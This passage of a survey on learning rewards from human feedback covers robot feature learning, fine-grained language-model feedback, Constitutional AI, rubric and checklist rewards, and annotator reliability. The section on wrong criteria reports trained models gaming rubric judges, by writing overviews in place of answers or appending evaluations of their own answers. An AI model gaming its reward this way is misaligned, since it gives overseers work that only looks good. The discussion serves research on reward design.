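When a sentence is ambiguous, the language model mostly marks too many components as relevant. This wastes data, since the learner has to find out by itself that the extra ones don't matter. Missing a relevant component is worse, because the penalty then trains the robot to disregard something the owner cares about. Clarifying the sentence removed many of the extra components but did not reduce the misses, and may have slightly increased them.

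The clarified sentences led to better rewards for new preferences. But Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round. A robot in someone's home couldn't tell which round that was. They also tested ambiguity only where a single feature mattered. If the laptop is next to the owner, a detour avoids both, so the demonstration can't show which one she meant.

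A mask can only select from components the robot already has. A language model can also write a new feature as a piece of computer code, as in *ELEMENTAL* (2024), where it works from a task description and a picture of a demonstration. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces a system called FLEX that revises such features after each complaint. Suppose a robot in a simulated kitchen measures its distance from its goal and from the fridge, and a person says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." FLEX makes three edits:

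1. It adds a function that calculates the distance from the stove.
2. It broadens this function to all heat sources, so that it also covers the kettle.
3. It removes the fridge, which has nothing to do with the complaint.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The researchers tested FLEX in seven situations that needed different combinations of these edits, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). FLEX scored 0.91 to 1.00. A method that could only add features scored 0.59 to 1.00, and a language model that rewrote the whole list in one go scored 0.64 to 0.99.

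In a longer test, a simulated arm received five corrections in a row while the objects around it changed. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The researchers also told twelve people what the robot should avoid and had them type their own corrections. These participants rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than the two alternatives they tried, but not significantly easier to use.

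FLEX also handles ambiguous complaints poorly. When several objects could explain a sentence, it instructs the language model to pick only the most likely one. "Keep the coffee away from that" therefore produces one feature, with no record that the owner might have meant something else. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) requests demonstrations that target the features it is unsure about. This seems safer, but the robot chooses those features from an existing list.

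FLEX also relies on common sense, which works for coffee and electronics but not for unusual preferences. If the owner worries about this laptop only because she borrowed it, a robot that generalizes to all electronics will make unnecessary detours around her phone. FLEX can generalize only over properties that someone has already listed for each object, such as "electronic" or "wooden". It also uses sentences only to decide which features matter, not how much they matter, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't change the weight.

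### Teaching once, using many times

A robot that learns a whole reward for each task has to learn about the laptop again every time. It can avoid this by learning a separate feature for the laptop. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of the work on feature traces, describes a version in which a person first teaches the robot each feature on its own and then teaches it how to combine them. For a later task that involves the same features, the robot only has to learn a new combination.

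Bobu and colleagues compared traces and demonstrations by the number of recorded states, not by the person's time, so it is uncertain how soon giving traces saves the person effort. Ten traces are probably too much trouble for something that matters once, but worthwhile for a laptop the robot will pass every day. Typing a sentence takes almost no effort, but the owner has less control over how the robot interprets it.

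A wrong feature also carries over to later tasks. If the laptop was on the desk in every trace, the network may have learned closeness to that spot instead of closeness to the laptop, since both fit the traces equally well. When the owner takes the laptop to the sofa, the robot will keep coffee away from the old spot and carry it over the laptop. Adjusting the weights can't fix this, because the error is in the feature. Bobu and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting traces with the laptop in various places, and the network could then handle a position it hadn't seen.

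The owner would have to know that this was necessary, or see that something had gone wrong. If a feature is written as code, a programmer can at least read which objects it refers to. For features learned by neural networks, Bobu and colleagues drew the learned values as a coloured map of the space around the arm. Their participants saw these maps only after they had finished teaching, but a robot could show one before it uses a new feature.

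## What counts as a feature when the agent is a language model?

A robot has a list of measurements, even if the one its owner cares about is missing, but a language model has only text. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and researchers usually treat each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the trajectory ends with the finished answer.

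Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether water boils faster at high altitudes and crosses out one word of the answer. Metz and colleagues point out that this mark is hard to classify. It could be instance-level feedback on the word as an action, or feature-level feedback on the finished text, since the word is also a detail of that text.

Under their formal definition, the same crossed-out word can be instance-level or feature-level feedback, depending on what the designer calls an action. If each token is an action, the word is a complete action in a complete state, and the feedback is instance-level with a very short temporal granularity. If the whole answer is one action, as it effectively is for a reward model that gives each answer a single score, the word is only one component of that action, and the feedback is feature-level.

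Metz and colleagues prefer a different solution. They suggest reserving "feature-level" for specific facts, or patterns in the text, that occur across many outputs.

### Three remarks that test the proposal

Suppose the chatbot writes, "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes," and the reader marks this sentence as false. If the software stores only the sentence's position and a −1, the feedback is instance-level, because it is about one passage in one answer. But the software could also store the claim, which might appear in other answers in different words, or the error type, "false", which also applies to false sentences on other topics. The proposal would count both claims and error types as features because they recur.

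A "too long" label passes the test more easily, since every answer has a length. However, 300 words may be too long for a question about the capital of France and too short for one about inheritance tax. The label needs a condition about the kind of question, just as the remark about the yellow tablecloth needed "in summer". A learner that ignores this condition will shorten its answers to every kind of question.

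"Never invent citations" is the clearest case of feedback about a feature, since it applies to every answer. But an invented citation can look exactly like a real one, so a learner that sees only the text may be unable to detect it without looking it up. The robot with no variable for its distance from the laptop has the same problem.

The proposal works well for rules, but it doesn't settle how to classify a mark on a passage. The classification depends on whether the stored record names the property that other answers might share. If it doesn't, the reward model has to learn the property from many marked examples.

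### Marking errors by type

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected feedback records that name the property at fault. They asked workers to look for three types of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. Workers marked the passages that contained the first two types and recorded missing information for the answer as a whole.

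Two workers annotated each of 300 answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement and whether part of a sentence was irrelevant. Wu and colleagues therefore scored relevance for each part of a sentence, truth for each sentence and completeness for each answer.

They trained a separate reward model for each error type. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for token t is

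r_t = Σ w_k R_k(segment ending at t) − κ ln [P_new(t) / P_start(t)]

R_k is the score from reward model k, and w_k is its weight. A reward model contributes only at the last token of a segment it scores. The second term, scaled by κ, penalizes the language model for giving the token a higher probability than it did before this training, which helps keep the text fluent.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-sentence answer, which contains the false sentence about boiling and a true one about its cause. The relevance model gives each sentence 0.3. The factuality model gives −0.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second, and the completeness model adds 0.3 at the end. With every weight set to 1 and no penalty, the reward totals −0.2 for the false sentence and 1.1 for the true one. A reward model trained on ordinary preferences gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't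 show where the problem is.

This is close to the linear model r = w · Φ, with learned error detectors as the features. Each mark concerns one passage, but a reward model trained on thousands of marks can recognize the same type of error elsewhere. The developer can also change the weights later without collecting new feedback, and Wu and colleagues found that this noticeably changed the answers. They also found that the three reward models compete, which is unsurprising since one penalizes padding and another penalizes omissions.

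In tests on long answers, this method did better on all three error types than training on preferences, according to both human and automatic evaluation. Workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, roughly as long as they took to compare all six pairs among four answers. They also agreed more often about the errors than about the comparisons.

These results don't show how much of the gain came from naming the error type and how much from locating the error. A second experiment isolated the effect of location by using only one error type, toxicity. Software trained on human annotations scored the text's toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the training gave the model a single reward for the low toxicity of the full text, while the other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the score. If the score is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after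 the third, the second sentence gets −0.5 and the third gets 0.1.

If an empty text scores 0, the sentence rewards add up to minus the final toxicity. Both versions therefore give the same total reward and differ only in where in the text they give it. The original model's toxicity, averaged over the most toxic of four outputs for each prompt, was 0.192. Rewarding the full text lowered it to 0.130, while rewarding each sentence lowered it to 0.081 and also produced more fluent text. Giving feedback at more points in a text can therefore help a great deal, even when the feature stays the same.

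### Replacing labels with principles

Wu and colleagues' workers still had to read and mark every answer in the dataset. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels about harm with a list of about ten written principles. They did this in two stages:

1. A language model answers prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Researchers then instruct it to criticize its answer according to a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it. After several rounds of this, they train a model on the final rewrites.
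2. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the better one according to a principle. These choices, together with human comparisons about helpfulness, train a reward model, which then trains the assistant.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels about harm. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favored an assistant trained to explain its refusals.

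A principle such as "avoid helping with crime" describes a pattern that recurs across outputs, so it counts as feature-level feedback under the proposal. But the reward model receives only pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, just as it would if a person had chosen between them. In terms of the formal definition, the translation function turns one feature-level statement into thousands of instance-level comparisons, which don't record the reason for each choice.

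Bai and colleagues argue that a short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels. They admit they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and think a larger group of stakeholders should revise them.

### Turning a rubric into a number

Much recent work keeps the criteria separate for longer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give every prompt its own rubric, a list of 7 to 20 criteria. A language model acts as judge and decides whether an answer meets each one. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

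r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Each criterion is a feature, and the rubric states its weight directly.

One rubric in the dataset concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3.

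An answer that applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data accurately and recommends all 780 units scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 5.3 = 0.32 if it meets no other criteria. An answer that recommends 150 units without any explanation meets the essential criterion about the dose and avoids the pitfall, so it scores 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36. With a weighted sum, an answer that makes a dangerous recommendation can therefore score almost as high as a safe one if its working is good.

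Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. It avoids fixed weights, but nobody can see exactly how much each criterion contributed.

For training, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini wrote them for a similar number of science prompts. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO then made answers more likely if they scored above the average for their prompt.

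The main comparison was with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The single-rating version did up to 31 per cent better, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7 per cent better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may reflect what this judge scores highly. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is less open to this objection.

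A separate experiment used HealthBench prompts for both training and testing:

| Basis for the reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method significantly beats comparison with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Access to a good answer seems to matter about as much as having a rubric.

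### Checklists taken from the request

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses the user's instruction to derive criteria for judging answers. A large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, takes the instruction and several answers of varying quality and lists the ways an answer could fail. It then turns these into yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100.

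The same model then judges each answer 25 times on each question, giving scores from 0 to 100, and the system averages them. If a program can check the requirement exactly, the system averages the judge's score with the program's result, which is either 0 or 100. The total is

score(y) = Σ w_j s_j(y) / Σ w_j

where s_j is the score on question j. For the instruction "make a sentence with 'dense'", one checklist asks whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). Suppose an answer is a good sentence without the word. If the judge gives it 20 on the first question, the program gives it 0 and the judge gives it 95 on the second, its total is (100 × 10 + 75 × 95) / 175 = 46.

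The researchers generated checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. They sampled two answers to each instruction and kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist question. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour the higher-scoring answers with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained the same model on pairs chosen by two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the same large judge without checklists.

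| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without checklists | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows specific instructions, and the other two test general helpfulness. The IFEval column uses the strictest scoring. Checklists were the only source that didn't lower any of these scores, but Skywork did better on both general tests, and much better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too strong. The best evidence for the checklists is the comparison with the same judge working without them, because the criteria are the main difference between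 the two.

Rubrics and checklists can also work alongside automatic checks of the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone. Rubrics can penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

### Whose feedback is it?

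People play very different parts in these methods:

| Method | Who writes the criteria | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Researchers | Workers, then reward models trained on their marks |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers | A language model |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A language model, usually with a reference answer | Another language model |
| Checklists | A language model, from a user's instruction | The same language model, plus programs |

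In the checklist method, the only human contribution to each example is the original request. A language model infers that conciseness, say, deserves a weight of 75, and the user has no chance to correct it. The result is hard to call human feedback, although the model may well be right about what the user wants.

Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that models can write criteria about as well as people when they have a good answer to work from. Criteria also help models apply a standard. When models had to tell a practitioner-approved medical answer from a deliberately altered one, a rubric made every model more accurate, and the smallest models improved the most.

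### When the criteria are wrong

A language model trained on a list of criteria will tend to learn the easiest way to satisfy them. In early checklist experiments, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added one requirement to every checklist: the answer should address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and suit the context.

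*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar behaviour in work by He and colleagues, whose models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers. That team also added criteria to catch these tricks, but such criteria only work against tricks that somebody has anticipated. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria in one test, the score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suggest that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make.

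Another possible response is to update the rubric during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that this only catches behaviour the model has already produced. It instead simulates attempts to exploit the rubric before training and repairs the weaknesses they expose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes "protocol-level rubrics", but language models still write the dimensions and judge the answers. If the writer and the judge share a blind spot, a better rubric format may not reveal it.

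Criteria can also overlap, which can give a quality more weight than anyone decided it should have. One checklist, for a question about how the coordination disorder dyspraxia affects command at a fire, has five items with weights of 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75. The last two reward leaving out irrelevant information and being concise. Together they make up 150 of the 420 points, or 36 per cent, while explaining the effects of dyspraxia is worth 24 per cent. The requirement that the researchers added to every checklist also penalizes excessive text, with a weight of 100.

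Narrower criteria also help avoid questions that cover several things at once. The checklist researchers rated 50 checklists by hand and found that the score for keeping each item to a single aspect rose from 68 to 90 when the model was shown sample answers. But two narrow items can still measure the same thing. Wu and colleagues avoided double counting by forbidding workers to mark a passage as both irrelevant and false, but this means that an irrelevant falsehood counts only as irrelevant.

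Omissions are harder to notice. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed set of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, missed what particular questions required. Using only the essential criteria from each rubric also lowered the score, from 37.2 to 34.9 per cent.

Checklists built from a user's request have a more serious weakness on safety. On a benchmark that tests whether a scoring method picks the better of two answers, checklist scores were right on 71.4 per cent of safety questions, against 93.0 per cent for Skywork and 90.5 per cent for ArmoRM. A checklist for a harmful request presumably scores an answer on whether it does what the user wanted. The researchers say their method isn't meant to replace safety training.

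It isn't clear whether a language model can tell when a checklist has left something out. The researchers rated checklists as more comprehensive when the model that wrote them had seen sample answers (82 against 74), but GPT-4o rated such checklists as less comprehensive (65 against 69). GPT-4o rated a larger set than the researchers did, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Finding the features in old preferences

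Developers already have large datasets of preferences without stated reasons. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) try to recover the properties people were responding to.

They use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that rewrites a language model's internal representation of a text as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives the first step as

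f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x is the original vector, W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A second step reconstructs x from f. Because only a few entries of f are active for any text, each one tends to represent something a person can recognize and name.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, applied this to the responses in six preference datasets, then selected the features that predicted which response people chose. Five to 10 concepts, such as writing several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the signal in each dataset. In the later version, which covers seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features explain most of the signal.

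Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences people expressed in it. If both answers in every pair have headers, the choices can't show whether anyone likes headers. Similarly, the tidying robot's owner couldn't show whether she cared about the glasses while careful handling and quiet always went together. When a preference is missing from the data, people may have been indifferent, or they may never have seen a pair that let them express it.

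Other researchers build similar features into the reward model itself. *SparseRM* (2025) examined the ten features most relevant to preferences about truthfulness and found that four directly concerned whether statements were correct, including one labelled as untrue remarks. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o described each feature from the texts that activated it. One feature that correlated with human approval represented structured, analytical content about calculation, programming or mathematics. The correlation doesn't show whether people like that structure or like correct answers, which often have it.

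*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset directly into written principles, without using internal features. The principles can reveal biases in the data that its collectors would not want a model to learn.

These recovered features are not feature-level feedback in themselves, because people only picked answers and researchers inferred the features afterwards. But people can now respond to the inferred features. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) expresses in ordinary language what a preference model has inferred, so that people can edit it. If a reader sees that the model favours headers and deletes that preference, her correction applies to every future answer, including those nobody has compared with another.

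## How can a learner tell which answers to trust?

An honest answer can still be wrong. The tidying robot's owner may have watched a blurred clip, judged something she knows little about, or answered while talking to somebody else. In the calculations so far, all her answers to the same kind of question counted equally, because β, the rationality coefficient, was fixed. The simplest way to use meta-level feedback about reliability is to let β depend on the context encoding C:

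P(A preferred to B | r, C) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(C) (r(A) − r(B)))]

The context C appears only in β, so as long as β is positive, C can change how much an answer counts but not which option it favors.

In the running example, the owner preferred a careful, slow, quiet clip to a careless, fast, loud one, and the robot assumed β = 2. Suppose the designer has set β to 0.5 for recordings that are hard to follow, and the owner adds that this recording was hard to follow.

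| She cares only about | Posterior at β = 2 | Probability of her choice at β = 0.5 | Posterior at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses | 0.468 | 0.622 | 0.384 |
| Speed | 0.063 | 0.378 | 0.233 |
| Quiet | 0.468 | 0.622 | 0.384 |

Her choice now counts against speed by a factor of 1.6, down from 7.4. The robot would need four independent answers about recordings like this to learn as much as from one answer about a clear recording. The glasses and quiet are still tied.

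The lower β helps most when she is wrong. If she had picked the careless clip by mistake, the robot's probability that she cares only about speed would have risen from 0.333 to 0.787 at β = 2, but only to 0.452 at β = 0.5.

The designer still has to estimate the 0.5. Ghosal and colleagues do this with a calibration phase, in which they tell people what reward to pursue and measure how often those people pick the better option. If one clip is better by a margin of 1 and people choose it 62 per cent of the time when the recording is poor, β is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5.

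### What a wrong β costs

In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from five answers about each of four known rewards, then used the estimate to learn an unknown reward from five more answers. This worked nearly as well as using the true β. A learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse when the simulated people were very unreliable. Overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it.

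Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that a low β is safe. They claim that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes, but the proof doesn't establish this. In the first section's example, the owner's true weights, (0.6, −0.8), gave her correct choice of clip A a probability of 73 per cent at β = 1. The weights (−0.45, −0.89), which describe someone who dislikes tidiness as well as noise, give that choice a probability of 90 per cent, so the true weights are not a maximum likelihood estimate. The advice to err on the low side therefore depends on the simulations and on the other proofs, which show that a high β makes the learner overconfident.

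Underestimating β can also lead to worse learning when the learner chooses what to ask. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both undervalued comparisons when it chose its questions, so it learned the reward less well. Even when β is the same for every type of feedback, the best type to ask for depends on its value. Demonstrations are the most informative when people are reliable, but comparisons are the most informative when they aren't, because there are many uninformative trajectories that an erratic person might demonstrate.

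Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons in a grid world where slippery controls made demonstrating hard. Estimating β helped the learner learn from demonstrations, and it helped a lot when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly.

β describes random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who fixed on the most intense moments, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β reduced the damage from short-sightedness and from the focus on intense moments, though often much less than knowing the exact bias would have. It didn't help with optimism or pessimism.

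### Testing what a person knows

A designer can also ask questions that measure a person's skill. Metz and colleagues' example is *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024). It starts from a failure of chatbot reward models, which often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user and too little to its truth. Singhal and colleagues blame much of this on annotators who can't judge the answers accurately.

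Suppose a reviewer knows history but not chemistry. She prefers true answers to false ones by a margin of 2, and her β is 1, so she picks the true answer to a history question 88 per cent of the time. She can't tell which chemistry answers are true, so she picks between them at random. If the questions are split evenly between the two subjects, she picks the true answer 69 per cent of the time overall, and a learner that ignores the subject will infer a margin of only 0.8. But she can always see which answer is longer, so the learner will infer the full strength of any preference she has for length.

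Lowering β for all her answers wouldn't correct this, because the learner would scale up its estimates for truth and length together. It has to account for her being unreliable about chemistry in particular. But ignoring her chemistry answers completely would lose what they reveal about length. A separate coefficient for each feature, like the one Merker and colleagues use for neglected features, would keep that information.

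Singhal and colleagues adjust the Bradley-Terry model to account for how well a person's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. In tests where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality and other important characteristics than models trained with existing methods did. They present the adjustment as a complement to other remedies, such as asking only easy questions, giving annotators an AI assistant, or relying mostly on AI feedback. It is not yet known how much more truthful a chatbot trained on such a model would be.

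Skill tests have to be fairly long to be useful. If a reviewer gets 8 out of 10 test questions right, each with a margin of 1, the best estimate of β is 1.4. But a 95 per cent confidence interval for her accuracy runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, so β could be anywhere between −0.2 and 3.7. Reviewers' ratings of their own skill are easier to collect, but they may be wrong in just the cases where the learner needs them.

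When supervision is unreliable, weighting comparisons better may not be the best solution. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, simulated unreliable demonstrations and comparisons with small language models and with people working under time limits. They conclude that refining the labels matters more than optimizing for preferences.

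### Estimating reliability from disagreement

Most preference datasets come without skill tests, and a few careless people can make the data much less reliable. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by visitors' votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) showed that a model can move by up to five places on such a leaderboard if 10 per cent of the votes are apathetic or malicious.

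When several people answer the same questions, their disagreements give some indication of who is reliable. Suppose one person prefers clip A in 88 per cent of repeated comparisons and another in 62 per cent. Their log odds are about 2 and 0.5, so if they want the same thing, the first person's β is about four times the second's. This ratio doesn't give either value of β, but it lets a learner weight the two people's answers correctly relative to each other.

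An early version of this idea, *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), estimated each trainer's consistency while the agent was learning, and coped even with trainers who gave deliberately bad feedback. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to language models with an algorithm called expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

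1. Given the current model and the current estimate of each annotator's reliability, calculate the probability that each label is correct.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to update the model and the reliability estimates.

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to A being better than B, and an annotator who is right 80 per cent of the time says B. Her label is correct with probability (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63. If she had said A, her label would be correct with probability 0.90.

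Several later methods also estimate reliability and quality together. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) does so for human raters, who may rush, guess or lose focus. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) does so for paid crowdworkers, some of whom click through tasks for the money. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also adjusts how strongly a language model trains on each pair based on how much the annotators agreed. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use language models as judges and give each one its own parameter.

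All of this can fail because the learner has no independent source of truth. If most reviewers believe the same persuasive falsehood, an expert who doesn't will look unreliable. A reviewer who simply wants something different from the rest will look unreliable too.

These estimates also complicate the idea of meta-level feedback. The identity of the person who gave an answer is context, but the learner uses that person's instance-level answers to estimate how far to trust her.

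### Asking which pair is easier to compare

Metz and colleagues' other example of meta-level feedback is the distinguishability query, in which a person sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to compare, and then states a preference within that pair only. Feng et al. (2024) introduced it in a workshop paper, *Comparing Comparisons*, and Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) published a fuller version under the same title.

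The questions that would teach a learner most are often hard for people to answer because they compare trajectories that differ only slightly. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) chose clips that several reward models disagreed about, and let people skip questions because these clips often looked identical to them. *DAPPER* (2025) asked people which of two robot behaviours came closer to a target. They found about 60 per cent of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but when they could tell the behaviours apart, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time at every level of similarity.

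Skipping a question mostly tells the learner that the options were close. A distinguishability query gets more out of the same difficulty, because an easier comparison usually has a larger difference in reward. If the pairs are (A, B) and (D, E), calling the first pair easier means that

|r(A) − r(B)| > |r(D) − r(E)|

In the first section, clip A had 5 items put away and 1 minute of noise, and clip B had 6 items and 3 minutes. Clips D and E both have 1 minute of noise, but D has 5 items put away and E has 4. With the owner's true weights, (0.6, −0.8), A scores 1 higher than B, and D scores 0.6 higher than E, so she says that she prefers A to B and that this pair is easier to compare than D and E.

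On its own, her preference for A would show that 2 minutes of noise matter more to her than one item. Adding the answer about ease gives −w₁ − 2w₂ > |w₁|. If she likes tidiness at all, then even one minute of noise matters more to her than one item. She has told the robot this without comparing two clips that differ by exactly one minute and one item.

Strength of preference also matters when outcomes are uncertain, where, as noted earlier, an ordering of trajectories isn't enough. If r(A) − r(B) is greater than r(D) − r(E), then r(A) + r(E) is greater than r(B) + r(D), so an even gamble between A and E is better than one between B and D. Feng and colleagues connect their queries to this kind of reward scale, and choose questions by balancing how informative they are against how easy they are to answer. Their experiments suggest faster learning from less data, particularly in classical control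 tasks, where strength of preference affects which policy is best. They also expect the queries to reduce mental effort, but that isn't obvious, because a person has to watch four clips to give one preference.

### What response times add

How long people take to answer reveals something similar, without anyone having to ask. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide.

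Suppose the evidence for A over B starts at 0 and grows on average by u per unit of time, where u is the difference in reward. Random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time also pushes it up and down. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and B when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a higher barrier.

Write c = 1 if she chooses A and c = −1 if she chooses B. At the moment she decides, the evidence equals a × c. The noise averages out to zero, so the average evidence at that moment must also equal u times the average decision time. Therefore

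a × mean(c) = u × mean(t), and so mean(c) / mean(t) = u / a

The ratio of mean choice to mean time thus rises in direct proportion to the strength of her preference. The model also gives the probability that she chooses A as 1 / [1 + exp(−2au)]. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 2a, so a cautious person is a reliable one. For a = 1, which corresponds to β = 2, the model predicts:

| Difference in reward, u | Picks the better option | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
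|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 3 |

When u goes from 2 to 3, her choices barely change, but her decisions become almost a third faster. Decision times also help with a problem from the first section, that comparisons alone can't separate β from the size of the reward. Choices give the product of a and u, and adding times gives their ratio, so we can work out both a and u. This works only because the model fixes the amount of noise.

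*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li et al., 2024) builds a learning method on this ratio. The learner has a limited total time to ask questions and must then name the person's favourite option. The method divides the average choice by the average decision time for each question, then uses linear regression to fit the weights on the options' features. This gives the weights divided by a, which is enough to rank the options for one person.

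Li and colleagues show why response times help most when preferences are strong. The information in a choice depends on how much the choice varies, and someone with a strong preference nearly always chooses the same way. With a = 1 and u = 3, the weight that measures this information is about 0.01 for choices alone. If every question is equally easy, the corresponding weight for choices and times together is at least 0.33. In their example, customers of an online shop skip almost every product, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one.

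In simulations, adding response times led to fewer wrong recommendations when preferences were strong, and made little difference when they were weak. Li and colleagues then fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real people's choices and response times, and simulated new answers from it. Their method again made fewer errors than methods that used choices alone, even when it didn't subtract the time people need to take in the question. Because the answers were simulated, the results show how much response times help if people follow the model, but are a weaker test of whether people do follow it.

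*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends this to larger learners, covering neural networks as well as linear rewards. For linear rewards, the error of the usual choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the true weights, while the variance of the new method grows only linearly. Small mistakes in estimating response times have little effect on the new method because they enter its error bounds only as second-order terms. The method did better than choices alone on simulated and partly simulated data, including an image task. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times to learn the strength of preferences when training reward models.

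*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that must work out a new person's reward from a few of her answers, without retraining. It proves that choices alone aren't enough to do this for every possible person, and that adding response times removes this limitation. But its version of the drift-diffusion model gives everyone the same barrier, so a person who is merely hasty would seem to have strong preferences.

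### Is any of this context?

If meta-level feedback yields only context, then on its own it should teach the robot nothing about what to do.

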